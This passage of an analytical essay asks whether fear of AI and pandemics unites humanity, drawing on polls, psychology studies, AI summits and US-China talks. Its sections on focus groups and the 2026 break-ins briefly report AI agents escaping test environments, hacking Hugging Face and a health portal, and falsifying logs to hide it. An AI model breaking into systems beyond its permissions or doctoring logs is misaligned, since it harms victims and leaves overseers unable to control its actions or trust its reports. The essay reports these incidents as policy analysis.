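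If the members finish the annex, they will have an agreement in the sense of the second step, with some binding contracts between WHO and drug companies. These contracts could matter a good deal, because a company that signs before an emergency will be legally bound when one comes. But they would not stop a government from blocking exports, as India did in 2021.

### After the emergency

The United States, WHO's largest funder for decades, will probably not take part. Trump stopped paying the agency in April 2020, accusing it of covering up for China, and began to withdraw that July. Joe Biden reversed the decision in 2021, but Trump restarted the withdrawal on his first day back in office. Rebel News reports that, according to the American government, the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The country also left the Paris Agreement that month. The United States has also rejected changes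 that WHO's members agreed in 2024 to the International Health Regulations, the existing binding rules on reporting outbreaks.

International generosity did not last either. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimates that aid for health in poorer countries peaked at about $80 billion in 2021 and fell to $39 billion in 2025. Some decline was natural as the emergency passed, but the 2025 figure was the lowest in about fifteen years. In June 2025 the American health secretary said his government would stop funding Gavi, which also pays for children's vaccines against diseases such as measles. Measured by willingness to help with unrelated losses, solidarity was weaker after COVID-19 than before it.

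Hindustan Times lists a few institutions that survive, including a World Bank fund that helps countries prepare for pandemics and a programme in South Africa that teaches poorer countries to make the newer kinds of vaccine. The programme may prove especially useful because countries that can make their own doses depend less on others donating their surplus.

European Union members showed more solidarity than the wider world did, although at first they refused one another masks. In the summer of 2020 they let the European Commission order vaccines for all of them and agreed to offer each country a share based on its population, so Malta did not have to bid against Germany. They also agreed to borrow 750 billion euros together and give out more than half of it as grants, with the largest amounts going to Italy and Spain, which the first wave had hit especially hard. German leaders also wanted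 to protect their export markets, and several northern governments resisted the grants for months. But the members already had a common parliament, court and budget, which they had used for decades. Fear of the pandemic helped them agree to joint borrowing on a scale they had long refused, and they will be repaying the debt until 2058.

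## Whether fear of AI makes people feel part of one humanity

People can picture an advanced AI as an outsider whose aims conflict with everyone's, whereas none of the earlier dangers gave humanity an outside enemy. If people see AI this way, it might unite them, as the visiting softball team briefly united the boys at Sherif's first camp.

AI catastrophe risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a civilizational scale, through misuse or by acting against human intentions. A catastrophe of that size would meet the definition of an existential threat, though researchers disagree about how likely one is. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of three leading AI companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The realists' hope depends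 on whether ordinary people share this fear, and on how it affects their feelings about foreigners.

### Jobs, misuse and extinction

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34 percent were mainly concerned and 16 percent mainly excited (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *Concern and excitement about AI*, 2025). Concern was highest among Americans and Italians, at about half, and lowest among South Koreans and Indians, at 16 and 19 percent (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025). Wealth doesn't explain the pattern, since South Korea is nearly as rich as Italy. In the United States, Pew found that the share who were mainly concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026.

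China was not among the 25 countries, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, included it in a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Agreement that AI needs regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in India and South Africa. But people can want regulation without being very afraid of AI. When respondents chose between proposals that put safety first and proposals that put innovation first, China was the only country where they had no statistically clear preference for safety.

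General concern about AI could be about anything from homework to human extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71 percent of Americans feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 percent worried that people might use it to stir up political chaos. Across various polls, about 60 percent of respondents say they are concerned about losing control of AI. All three fears look common when pollsters ask about them separately, but people worry less about themselves than about everyone else. Only 41 percent of employed Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they were worried about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI.

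People give existential risk from AI less priority when they have to rank it against other worries. For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China in summer 2024 and asked them to rank their worries from a list of seven. Autonomous weapons and job losses came first, while existential risk was in the middle.

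Small differences in wording make many of these figures impossible to compare. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70 percent of American voters in a July 2023 poll agreed with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two-thirds of American adults told the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, that advanced AI without proper safeguards would probably cause "significant harm to humanity". For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), respondents in nine countries answered whether unchecked AI "could pose existential threats". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can agree that it should be a priority and that AI could pose existential threats, yet reject the claim that AI would probably cause significant harm, while someone who expects mass unemployment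 and nothing worse might accept only that claim.

It is also unclear how much AI matters to people compared with other problems. In a June 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 rich and emerging countries, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration and rivalry between states (GZERO Media, 2026). A year earlier, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment in a survey of about 10,000 Americans and Europeans (Trippenbach et al.). The difference may come from a year of news, the choice of countries or the later survey's phrase "next five years".

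People may agree that extinction is a serious danger and still do nothing about it. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four messages at a time, in 15 rounds, and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers are campaigners trying to mobilize the public, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about existential risk to fail. Part of their explanation is terror management theory, which has done badly in recent replications. They also argue that people respond less to dangers they cannot connect with their own lives. Niebuhr made a similar complaint about ultimate perils in 1945.

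A real event can make the danger easier to imagine. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes American focus groups that the research firm held in July and August 2026. In July, warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals to worry about catastrophe but mostly failed with conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Several brought up films such as *The Terminator*. Engagious thought the new script was much more persuasive, but the groups were small, and the firm had also changed other parts of the script.

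### A robot for a son-in-law

The most direct test of whether machines can unite people predates most of the fear of AI. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) proposed that robots make the differences between human groups look small. Christians and Muslims, for example, hold different beliefs but are all flesh and blood. They predicted that thinking about robots would make people feel closer to humanity as a whole, and so less prejudiced. They ran six studies with more than 3,000 Americans in total.

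| Study | People | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | Measured anxiety about robots and prejudice against other groups | The more anxious people were about robots, the less prejudiced they were (correlations of –0.16 to –0.25) |
| 2 | 323 | Gave people an article saying robots were taking more jobs, or one calling this a myth | Slightly less prejudice after the first article (about 0.2 standard deviations) |
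| 3 | 599 | Had people rate four groups for roles such as doctor or child's spouse, with or without a robot to rate as well | Ratings of the human groups were 7.7 points higher out of 100 with the robot |
| 4 | 729 | Had people share out imaginary bonuses in a community with or without robots | The gap between White and Black workers was $1.29 with robots and $4.67 without |
| 5 | 583 | Had people write about robots, an anxious moment or their breakfast | Those who wrote about robots identified with one more group out of 12, but were no less prejudiced overall |
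| 6 | 607 | Gave people a text about robots or a neutral one | People felt closer to humanity after the robot text, and rated other groups 5.2 points higher |

Across the studies, robots reduced prejudice by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, about as small an effect as the bias towards compatriots that Romano and colleagues measured. The researchers had published their predictions for the third, fourth and sixth studies in advance, and the results mostly matched them. The sixth study retested the idea from the fifth with a better-tested measure of closeness to humanity, and the effect was about the same among White, Black and Hispanic Americans.

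Some of these results have more mundane explanations. Someone who would normally rate an immigrant son-in-law at 70 may put him at 78 when he also has to place a humanoid robot near the bottom of the same scale, without feeling any warmer towards immigrants. The text in the sixth study told people to consider how they might feel "about other humans" if robots became more common, which hints at the answer the researchers hoped for. In the first study, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer from all of that person's answers before fitting their main models. This corrects for people who mark everything high, but it can also create a negative link by itself, because anyone whose answer about robots is above their own average must have other answers below it.

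The bonus study is harder to dismiss, because people divided a budget rather than marking a scale. But the gap that shrank was less than 5 percent of the average bonus, which was about $100. The money was also imaginary, and none of it was the participants' own.

Fear does not seem to have been necessary. The robots in the bonus study lived and worked peacefully beside the humans, and the rating study only added a robot to the list. Both studies reduced prejudice, and Jackson and colleagues concluded that this did not require a shared threat. If they are right, the contrast with something that isn't human brings people together, and a friendly robot would work as well as a hostile one. The realists expected danger to unite people, so even if the results are sound, they would support a different theory from the realists'.

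The contrast may also be weaker with the AI that most people use, which has no body and talks to them in their own language. Jackson and colleagues suspected that robots unite people only when the robots look like a separate group, as humanoid factory workers might. A self-checkout till looks more like a change in the economy, which could make people compete with one another. Their data from 37 countries fit this concern, since the countries that automated fastest over 42 years also saw larger rises in open prejudice, partly because more people were out of work.

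### Blaming immigrants for the machines

In the same year, psychologists working with far more people came to nearly the opposite conclusion. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with 31,581 participants. Seven used surveys taken in the United States and Europe between 1986 and 2017. People who thought automation was worse for workers also tended to have more negative attitudes towards immigrants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, this was true even among people with similar politics and similar worries about other threats to jobs.

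The last study was an experiment in which participants chose which workers a company should lay off. Some read that the company was automating, and others that it was restructuring. The Association for Psychological Science reports that those in the automation group laid off a larger share of the immigrant workers.

Machines may unite or divide people depending on what people are thinking about. Jackson's participants mostly compared humans with robots, while those in the layoff experiment had to decide which humans would lose their jobs. A worker who expects only ten jobs to survive has a reason to care who gets them. Jackson and colleagues thought better information might help, because people who don't know a machine took their job may blame a foreigner instead.

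Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, had already run three similar experiments, which Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes. She gave people evidence that automation was a bigger threat to jobs than immigration or trade, but they went on opposing immigration and trade as before. The result suggests that information alone does not shift the blame to automation, though reading a few facts is not the same as losing a job to a machine.

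Later studies have looked at people whose jobs machines could do, whether or not they worry about it. *Misattributed Blame* (2021) uses a survey from the 2016 American election. Workers in jobs at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want limits on immigration, even after allowing for the usual explanations of such views. Buzzelli's *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks* (2023) found that people in six rich countries who lose out from automation tend to blame migrants for their troubles. So automation can make people more hostile to foreigners even if they never think about it. But these studies compare different people, and workers in such jobs may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

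All this research is about jobs, where one worker's loss can be another's gain. Nobody would gain from an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, so fear of catastrophe might unite people even if fear for their jobs divides them. The surveys are discouraging, though, because people worry about jobs at least as much as about catastrophe and seem much more willing to act on their worries about jobs.

### A common danger or a race with China

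A government or newspaper can describe the same technology as a danger to everybody or as a race that its own country must win. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, reported an experiment that compared such descriptions among Americans. All the participants first read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some then read one of three short articles. The first quoted an American security official and argued for investing heavily to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

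Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 percent. None of the articles did much to raise support for cooperating with China, even though one of them appealed directly to a common humanity. The two warnings quoted different men, so readers may have reacted to Musk and Hawking rather than to what the warnings said. But there was no evidence that adding humanity to the warning made it more effective. The experiment also shows that some people can become less keen on a race without becoming more willing to work with their rival. At the time, Americans barely saw cooperation and military investment as alternatives, and 29 percent of those who wanted to cooperate with China also wanted to spend more on military AI.

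More recent polls have presented Americans with the choice more directly. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result. In a survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, more people thought a Chinese lead in AI endangered Americans than thought rapid development at home did. Mentioning China also weakened support for restrictions, although even then only a minority chose rapid development. TIME reports a 2024 poll in which 63 percent of voters wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14 percent disagreed.

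Many Americans evidently want to slow AI down at home and also keep it away from China. Such restraint might still make everyone safer, but it is not evidence of fellow feeling. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes a survey in which only 5 percent of Americans thought AI would improve relations between the two countries. Only 22 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

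International rules are fairly popular as long as people don't have to pay for them. Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of proposals that differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, but chose international rules only about 3 points more often than national ones. Brazilians, Germans, Indians, South Africans and Britons preferred international rules, the Chinese preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. China and the United States have the most advanced AI, so an agreement without them would achieve little.

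Fear did not obviously make people more internationalist. People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, but those most in favour of international rules were the people who already believed in solving global problems together, even if their country gave up some sovereignty. These comparisons can't show what would happen if people became more frightened, but someone can want safer AI without wanting foreigners to have any say in it.

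People seem willing to accept some common authority. Gallego and colleagues offered people agreements that varied in who wrote them, how many countries joined and who enforced them. The most popular had wide membership and were led by the United Nations, and people generally preferred some enforcement to none. In an American survey by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, 74 percent favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Support was down from 81 percent in 2024, and Republicans and Democrats hardly differed.

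Some people want a common authority because they distrust foreigners. In the focus groups, some conservative men worried that China would not limit itself if the United States did. Engagious reports that most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Such an agreement would be something like the dam board, the third step on the scale, and the men could support it without caring what happens to anyone in China.

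### Paying for strangers

A person can become less prejudiced without agreeing to give anything up for people in other countries. The outsiders in the robot studies were immigrants and people of another race, religion or sexual orientation, and most of those an American is likely to meet live in the United States. An Ohio man who becomes more willing to have a Muslim doctor may still be unwilling to send money to Pakistan. The change may also not last, since the researchers measured attitudes within minutes.

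Such feelings may not lead to action. In Sparkman and colleagues' pandemic experiments, the writing exercise made people feel closer to humanity but did not make them more helpful. Surveys about money are more encouraging. *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025) surveyed 12,000 people in eleven rich countries about policies that would send money abroad, varying the size of the transfers and the countries taking part. Global inequality was not a prominent concern for respondents, but they considered it a serious injustice. If people will pay to address a problem they seldom think about, fear of AI might not have to be very strong to make a difference. But the respondents' answers did not commit them to paying, and the survey was about poverty rather than AI.

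A better study would combine the different descriptions of AI with a real sacrifice. Researchers could recruit people in the United States, China and several other countries, and randomly give each person one of four texts of equal length. The first would describe an AI that escapes human control and threatens everyone. The second would describe an equally large danger from a rival country using AI as a weapon. The third would be about AI taking jobs, and the fourth about something dull, such as how a data centre cools its computers.

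Everyone would then receive $20 and could give some of it to families who had lost their homes in a flood, either in their own country or in the rival one. A flood is unrelated to AI, so a gift to the rival country's families would not protect the giver from it. If the first text raised only people's willingness to pay for AI safety, it would have produced the kind of alliance that Niebuhr expected to break up. If it also raised gifts to the rival country's families, and by more than the second text did, that would be the first direct evidence for the realists' hope. Fagley would have predicted that the second text would reduce those gifts.

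A world community also requires people to obey decisions they opposed. After making their gifts, participants could join groups drawn equally from both countries and vote on how to spend another sum. Those who lost the vote would then choose whether to contribute their share as the majority had decided or keep it without penalty. The researchers would need to repeat all this with the same people about three months later, without showing them the texts again.

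Such a study is affordable. To have a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the robot studies, researchers would need about 310 people per text. The real effect is probably smaller, and detecting one of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 2,100 people per text, or 8,400 per country. If the researchers carried out one in ten of the $20 decisions, chosen at random, the gifts would cost about $17,000 per country. Telling participants those odds should not affect the result, since payment made no difference in the three countries where Romano and colleagues could check.

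Researchers can also study the effects of real events, although they can't control them. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 Americans in the last week of June 2026, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. All of them belong to a panel, so Pew can survey them again to see whether the news made them more worried about AI. To learn whether it also made them feel closer to foreigners, Pew would have needed to ask about that in June.

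## What governments and companies have agreed in the face of AI risk

Politicians took up AI risk within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, before they could know how their voters felt about it. Campaigners had first appealed to the companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced his own AI company that July.

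Company heads did sign the one-sentence statement on extinction that followed in May 2023. It probably helped that the statement required nothing of them, so they could keep training new models. The statement expressed only shared alarm, the first of the four steps.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments then held a series of summits, which produced four main texts. All of them are voluntary.

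| Text | Who accepted it | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China | To study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | To publish the level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep below it |
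| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | To promote open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | To cooperate on spreading the benefits of AI |

At Bletchley Park in England, American and Chinese officials agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. But their agreement did not require governments to change anything that companies did. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with several companies that governments should test new models before their release. Britain and the United States set up testing institutes, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led an international report on the evidence. These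 useful results required only the weakest kind of agreement between states.

The companies promised more in Seoul than governments had at Bletchley, because they named a condition under which they would stop. One of them, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. However, each company sets its own limit, judges whether a model has crossed it, and can change the limit later. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its safety rules that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The students in the threshold games faced the same difficulty, since they gained by keeping a pledge only if the others kept theirs.

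The statement from the Paris AI summit was so mild that the United States could reject it for asking too much and Britain for asking too little. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. The British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not deal properly with national security, though some critics suspected that it mainly wanted to stay close to Washington. The common view that both countries abandoned AI safety at Paris therefore describes the United States better than Britain.

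Both countries signed the New Delhi text a year later, which contained even less for them to object to. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told that summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. By then both countries had dropped the word "safety" from the names of their testing institutes. Over the four texts, the number of participating countries almost tripled, while mentions of catastrophe nearly disappeared. The summits hardly moved the world up the scale after 2023, because more governments were agreeing to less.

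### Forty experts who cannot give orders

The United Nations has the advantage that almost every country already belongs to it. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States drafted and China co-sponsored. That July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries, which the United States supported. Both passed without a vote, as did the creation of two new bodies in August 2025.

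The UN General Assembly has created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals for three years and write a yearly report. The Assembly told them to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but may not tell governments what to do about it. They must also leave out military uses. The dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers that ends with a summary by its chairs. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

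The UN General Assembly appointed the experts on its AI panel in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel an overreach. Such a panel can still matter a great deal. Scientific assessments gave members of the ozone treaty reasons to tighten limits they had already agreed on, but the AI panel will report to governments that have no common limits.

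The United Nations has also given governments an opportunity to act like a community. Its secretary-general, António Guterres, has asked for a fund of about $3 billion to give poorer countries skills, data and computing power. So far the fund is mainly a request, but if rich countries paid into it generously, they would be helping others share in the benefits of AI, which goes somewhat beyond cooperating against a shared threat.

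Binding rules on AI exist, but not where the danger is greatest. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature, and the United States and Britain signed it. The treaty deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not cover national defence, and it gives governments wide choice in how they apply it to private companies.

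The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further by requiring companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to test them, reduce the largest risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine offenders up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Within Europe this is a common authority, the third step, because it can compel a company that disagrees, and no single member state can exempt a company. But the members already had a common parliament and court, as they did when they borrowed together during COVID-19, so fear of AI did not have to create the authority. The Act also exempts military uses, and a company that finds the rules too strict can keep its best model out of Europe while selling it elsewhere.

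### The response to the break-ins

In summer 2026, governments and companies had actual AI incidents to respond to, not only forecasts. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered three organizations' systems during badly configured tests.

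These break-ins were far from an existential threat, but Niebuhr's complaint about ultimate perils applied less to them because they resembled the feared event on a smaller scale and had named victims.

People inside the industry responded first. In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments then cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did.

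According to the Indian news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Amodei's commitment on evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right". This agreement was remarkable because the three men are bitter competitors, and Musk's disputes have led to lawsuits. But Altman matched only the part of Amodei's plan that a company can carry out alone. An evaluator working inside a company can discover that a model is dangerous and say so, while the company goes on training it at the same speed.

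Coordinating the pace of AI development is much harder. A company that slows down by itself loses customers and researchers to those that don't. American companies that agree to hold back their products together may be breaking antitrust law, which exists to stop such arrangements between competitors. They would probably need the government's permission, and a government order would be better. Employees have even less power, since they can sign letters or resign but cannot decide when a model is ready.

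Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, reported that he implied the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. These delays are evidence that companies will slow down somewhat when they are frightened. But a prudent company would do the same out of self-interest, since it would be held responsible if its agents broke into a government's computers. The delays therefore show little about whether a company would slow down to protect someone else.

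Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all* (2026). The Council was the right audience because it is the only part of the United Nations that can give orders to every member, and in principle it could set limits on AI immediately. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such an order, a power that Baruch wanted to remove in 1946. Nobody had to vote at the briefing, so it only expressed shared alarm, though the speakers knew the technology well and had money to lose.

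Six days later President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police". Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force.

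AI auditors are useful and might find faults that a hurried company would miss, but the accord doesn't require anyone to act on their reports. Banks take their auditors seriously partly because regulators and courts can act on an auditor's report. The accord also doesn't belong on the second step, because only one state took part and no Chinese company signed. It is a promise by American companies to their own government, and a future president or chief executive can ignore it.

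Trump did not intend it to slow AI down. On the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. A few days earlier he had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). By November he was telling other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. He also called AI "almost completely good" and said "we have to watch it".

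Others continued to raise the alarm without him. VOA reports that on 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people would struggle to control a machine a thousand times smarter than they are. Two months earlier, Meta had seen no need for a general slowdown. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She belonged to the minority party, and her proposal would have applied only to the United States.

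### A line between Washington and Beijing

An agreement that slowed development of the most advanced AI would need both the United States and China. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but did not hold a second round. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither military had shown any desire to hand that decision to AI, though it may restrain future leaders.

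Trump and Xi agreed to new talks in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials defended the talks as a way to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good reason to talk to a rival, but it also shows that governments can discuss a common danger mainly to learn about each other.

In New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries set up a system to warn each other about AI incidents. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that when Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, the two governments agreed to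 set up the system and to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November.

China's commerce ministry described the September session as the first AI dialogue under China's trade consultations with the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This link to trade gives officials a regular occasion to meet, but it could also expose the AI talks to quarrels over tariffs, since the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

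The warning channel is the most practical result so far, and it resembles the hotline of 1963. But Kennedy and Khrushchev knew whether they had launched a missile, while a government may not know what a private company's software has done. If an AI agent that a Chinese company is testing breaks into an Ohio hospital's computers, several things must happen for a warning to work. The company must notice the break-in and admit its fault to a government that can punish it. Beijing must decide to tell Washington, even though the warning will reveal something about what the agent can do. American officials must then believe that the break-in was an accident.

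At each of these stages, someone may prefer to keep quiet, but silence is risky too, because the hospital will discover the break-in anyway and Washington may interpret it as an attack. Both governments therefore have a selfish reason to use the channel, and neither has to trust the other much.

The United States and China still have to build most of a system for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government first needs a domestic system that makes large AI companies report such incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other, and employ technical staff to handle the warnings. California has required the largest developers to report critical incidents to the state since January 2026, but this falls short of a system for notifying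 China. Each government would also have to answer when the other calls. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. According to VOA, he said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, the summer's break-ins were enough to get the two governments to promise warnings, but it would take a more frightening event to get them to agree to more.

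In a November speech, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session was set for 27 November. By early December, neither government appears to have announced any result or publicly confirmed that the session took place, and the dialogue had not yet produced a published standard, threshold or test. This need not mean the talks failed, since officials sometimes get more done quietly.

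The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, before their talks with Vladimir Putin. The next day Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This would go well beyond the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons. However, VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems.

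The Czech report also notes that involvement could mean a commander approves a whole operation once or confirms every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Checking would be extremely hard. A satellite can count missile silos, but a drone looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved its target, and either side could remove the person by changing the software in the middle of a war. Seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, the American secretary of war had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command.

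Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" for AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would apply. Still, this was a real change for a president who had argued that regulation would give China the lead. The warning channel, the military understanding and the guardrails reach the second step because they are all agreements between states. But only the channel has much content yet, and nobody outside the two governments can enforce any of them.

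### Whoever wins

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced AI chips in other countries' data centres. Renting had let them use chips they could not legally import. Bessent was in charge of reassuring China about AI, but his department helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

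The United States began limiting chip exports to China in October 2022. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the country had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Trump has been less consistent. He allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip. Scott Bessent, his Treasury secretary, says few Chinese buyers have ordered it because China is trying to develop its own.

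A lead could make everyone safer. If American companies were a year ahead, they could spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be first. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, has also argued for strict export controls. But a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it, and American officials mostly describe the lead as something to keep. Asked how the United States could cooperate with China and also win the race, Bessent replied that these were "very different" matters. According to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous*, he said that "we must stay ahead" because American laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" in the same appearance in which he announced the joint guardrails.

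That belief seriously weakens the realists' hope, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two countries can each race to build advanced AI or hold back. If they avoid catastrophe, each country values finishing first at 100, level at 60 and second at 20. Each values catastrophe at 0. The chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if both hold back, 20 percent if one races and 30 percent if both do. Multiplying each value by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives these results for one country.

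| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 57 | 16 |
| This country races | 80 | 42 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so each ends up with a payoff of 42 when both could have had 57. More fear changes this surprisingly little. If its rival is holding back, a government would prefer to do the same only if it put the danger of racing alone above 43 percent. If its rival is racing, it would have to put the danger of a two-sided race above about 73 percent before it preferred to hold back.

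Now suppose that winning matters less, so that finishing first is worth 70 and finishing second 50, while the dangers stay the same. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth 56, slightly less than the 57 from holding back together. Each country still races if it expects the other to, but an agreement that both could check would now hold, because neither would want to break it. So the governments could make an agreement possible without fearing AI more, if each feared the other's victory less. At present, their leaders tell the public that the other country's victory is something to fear.

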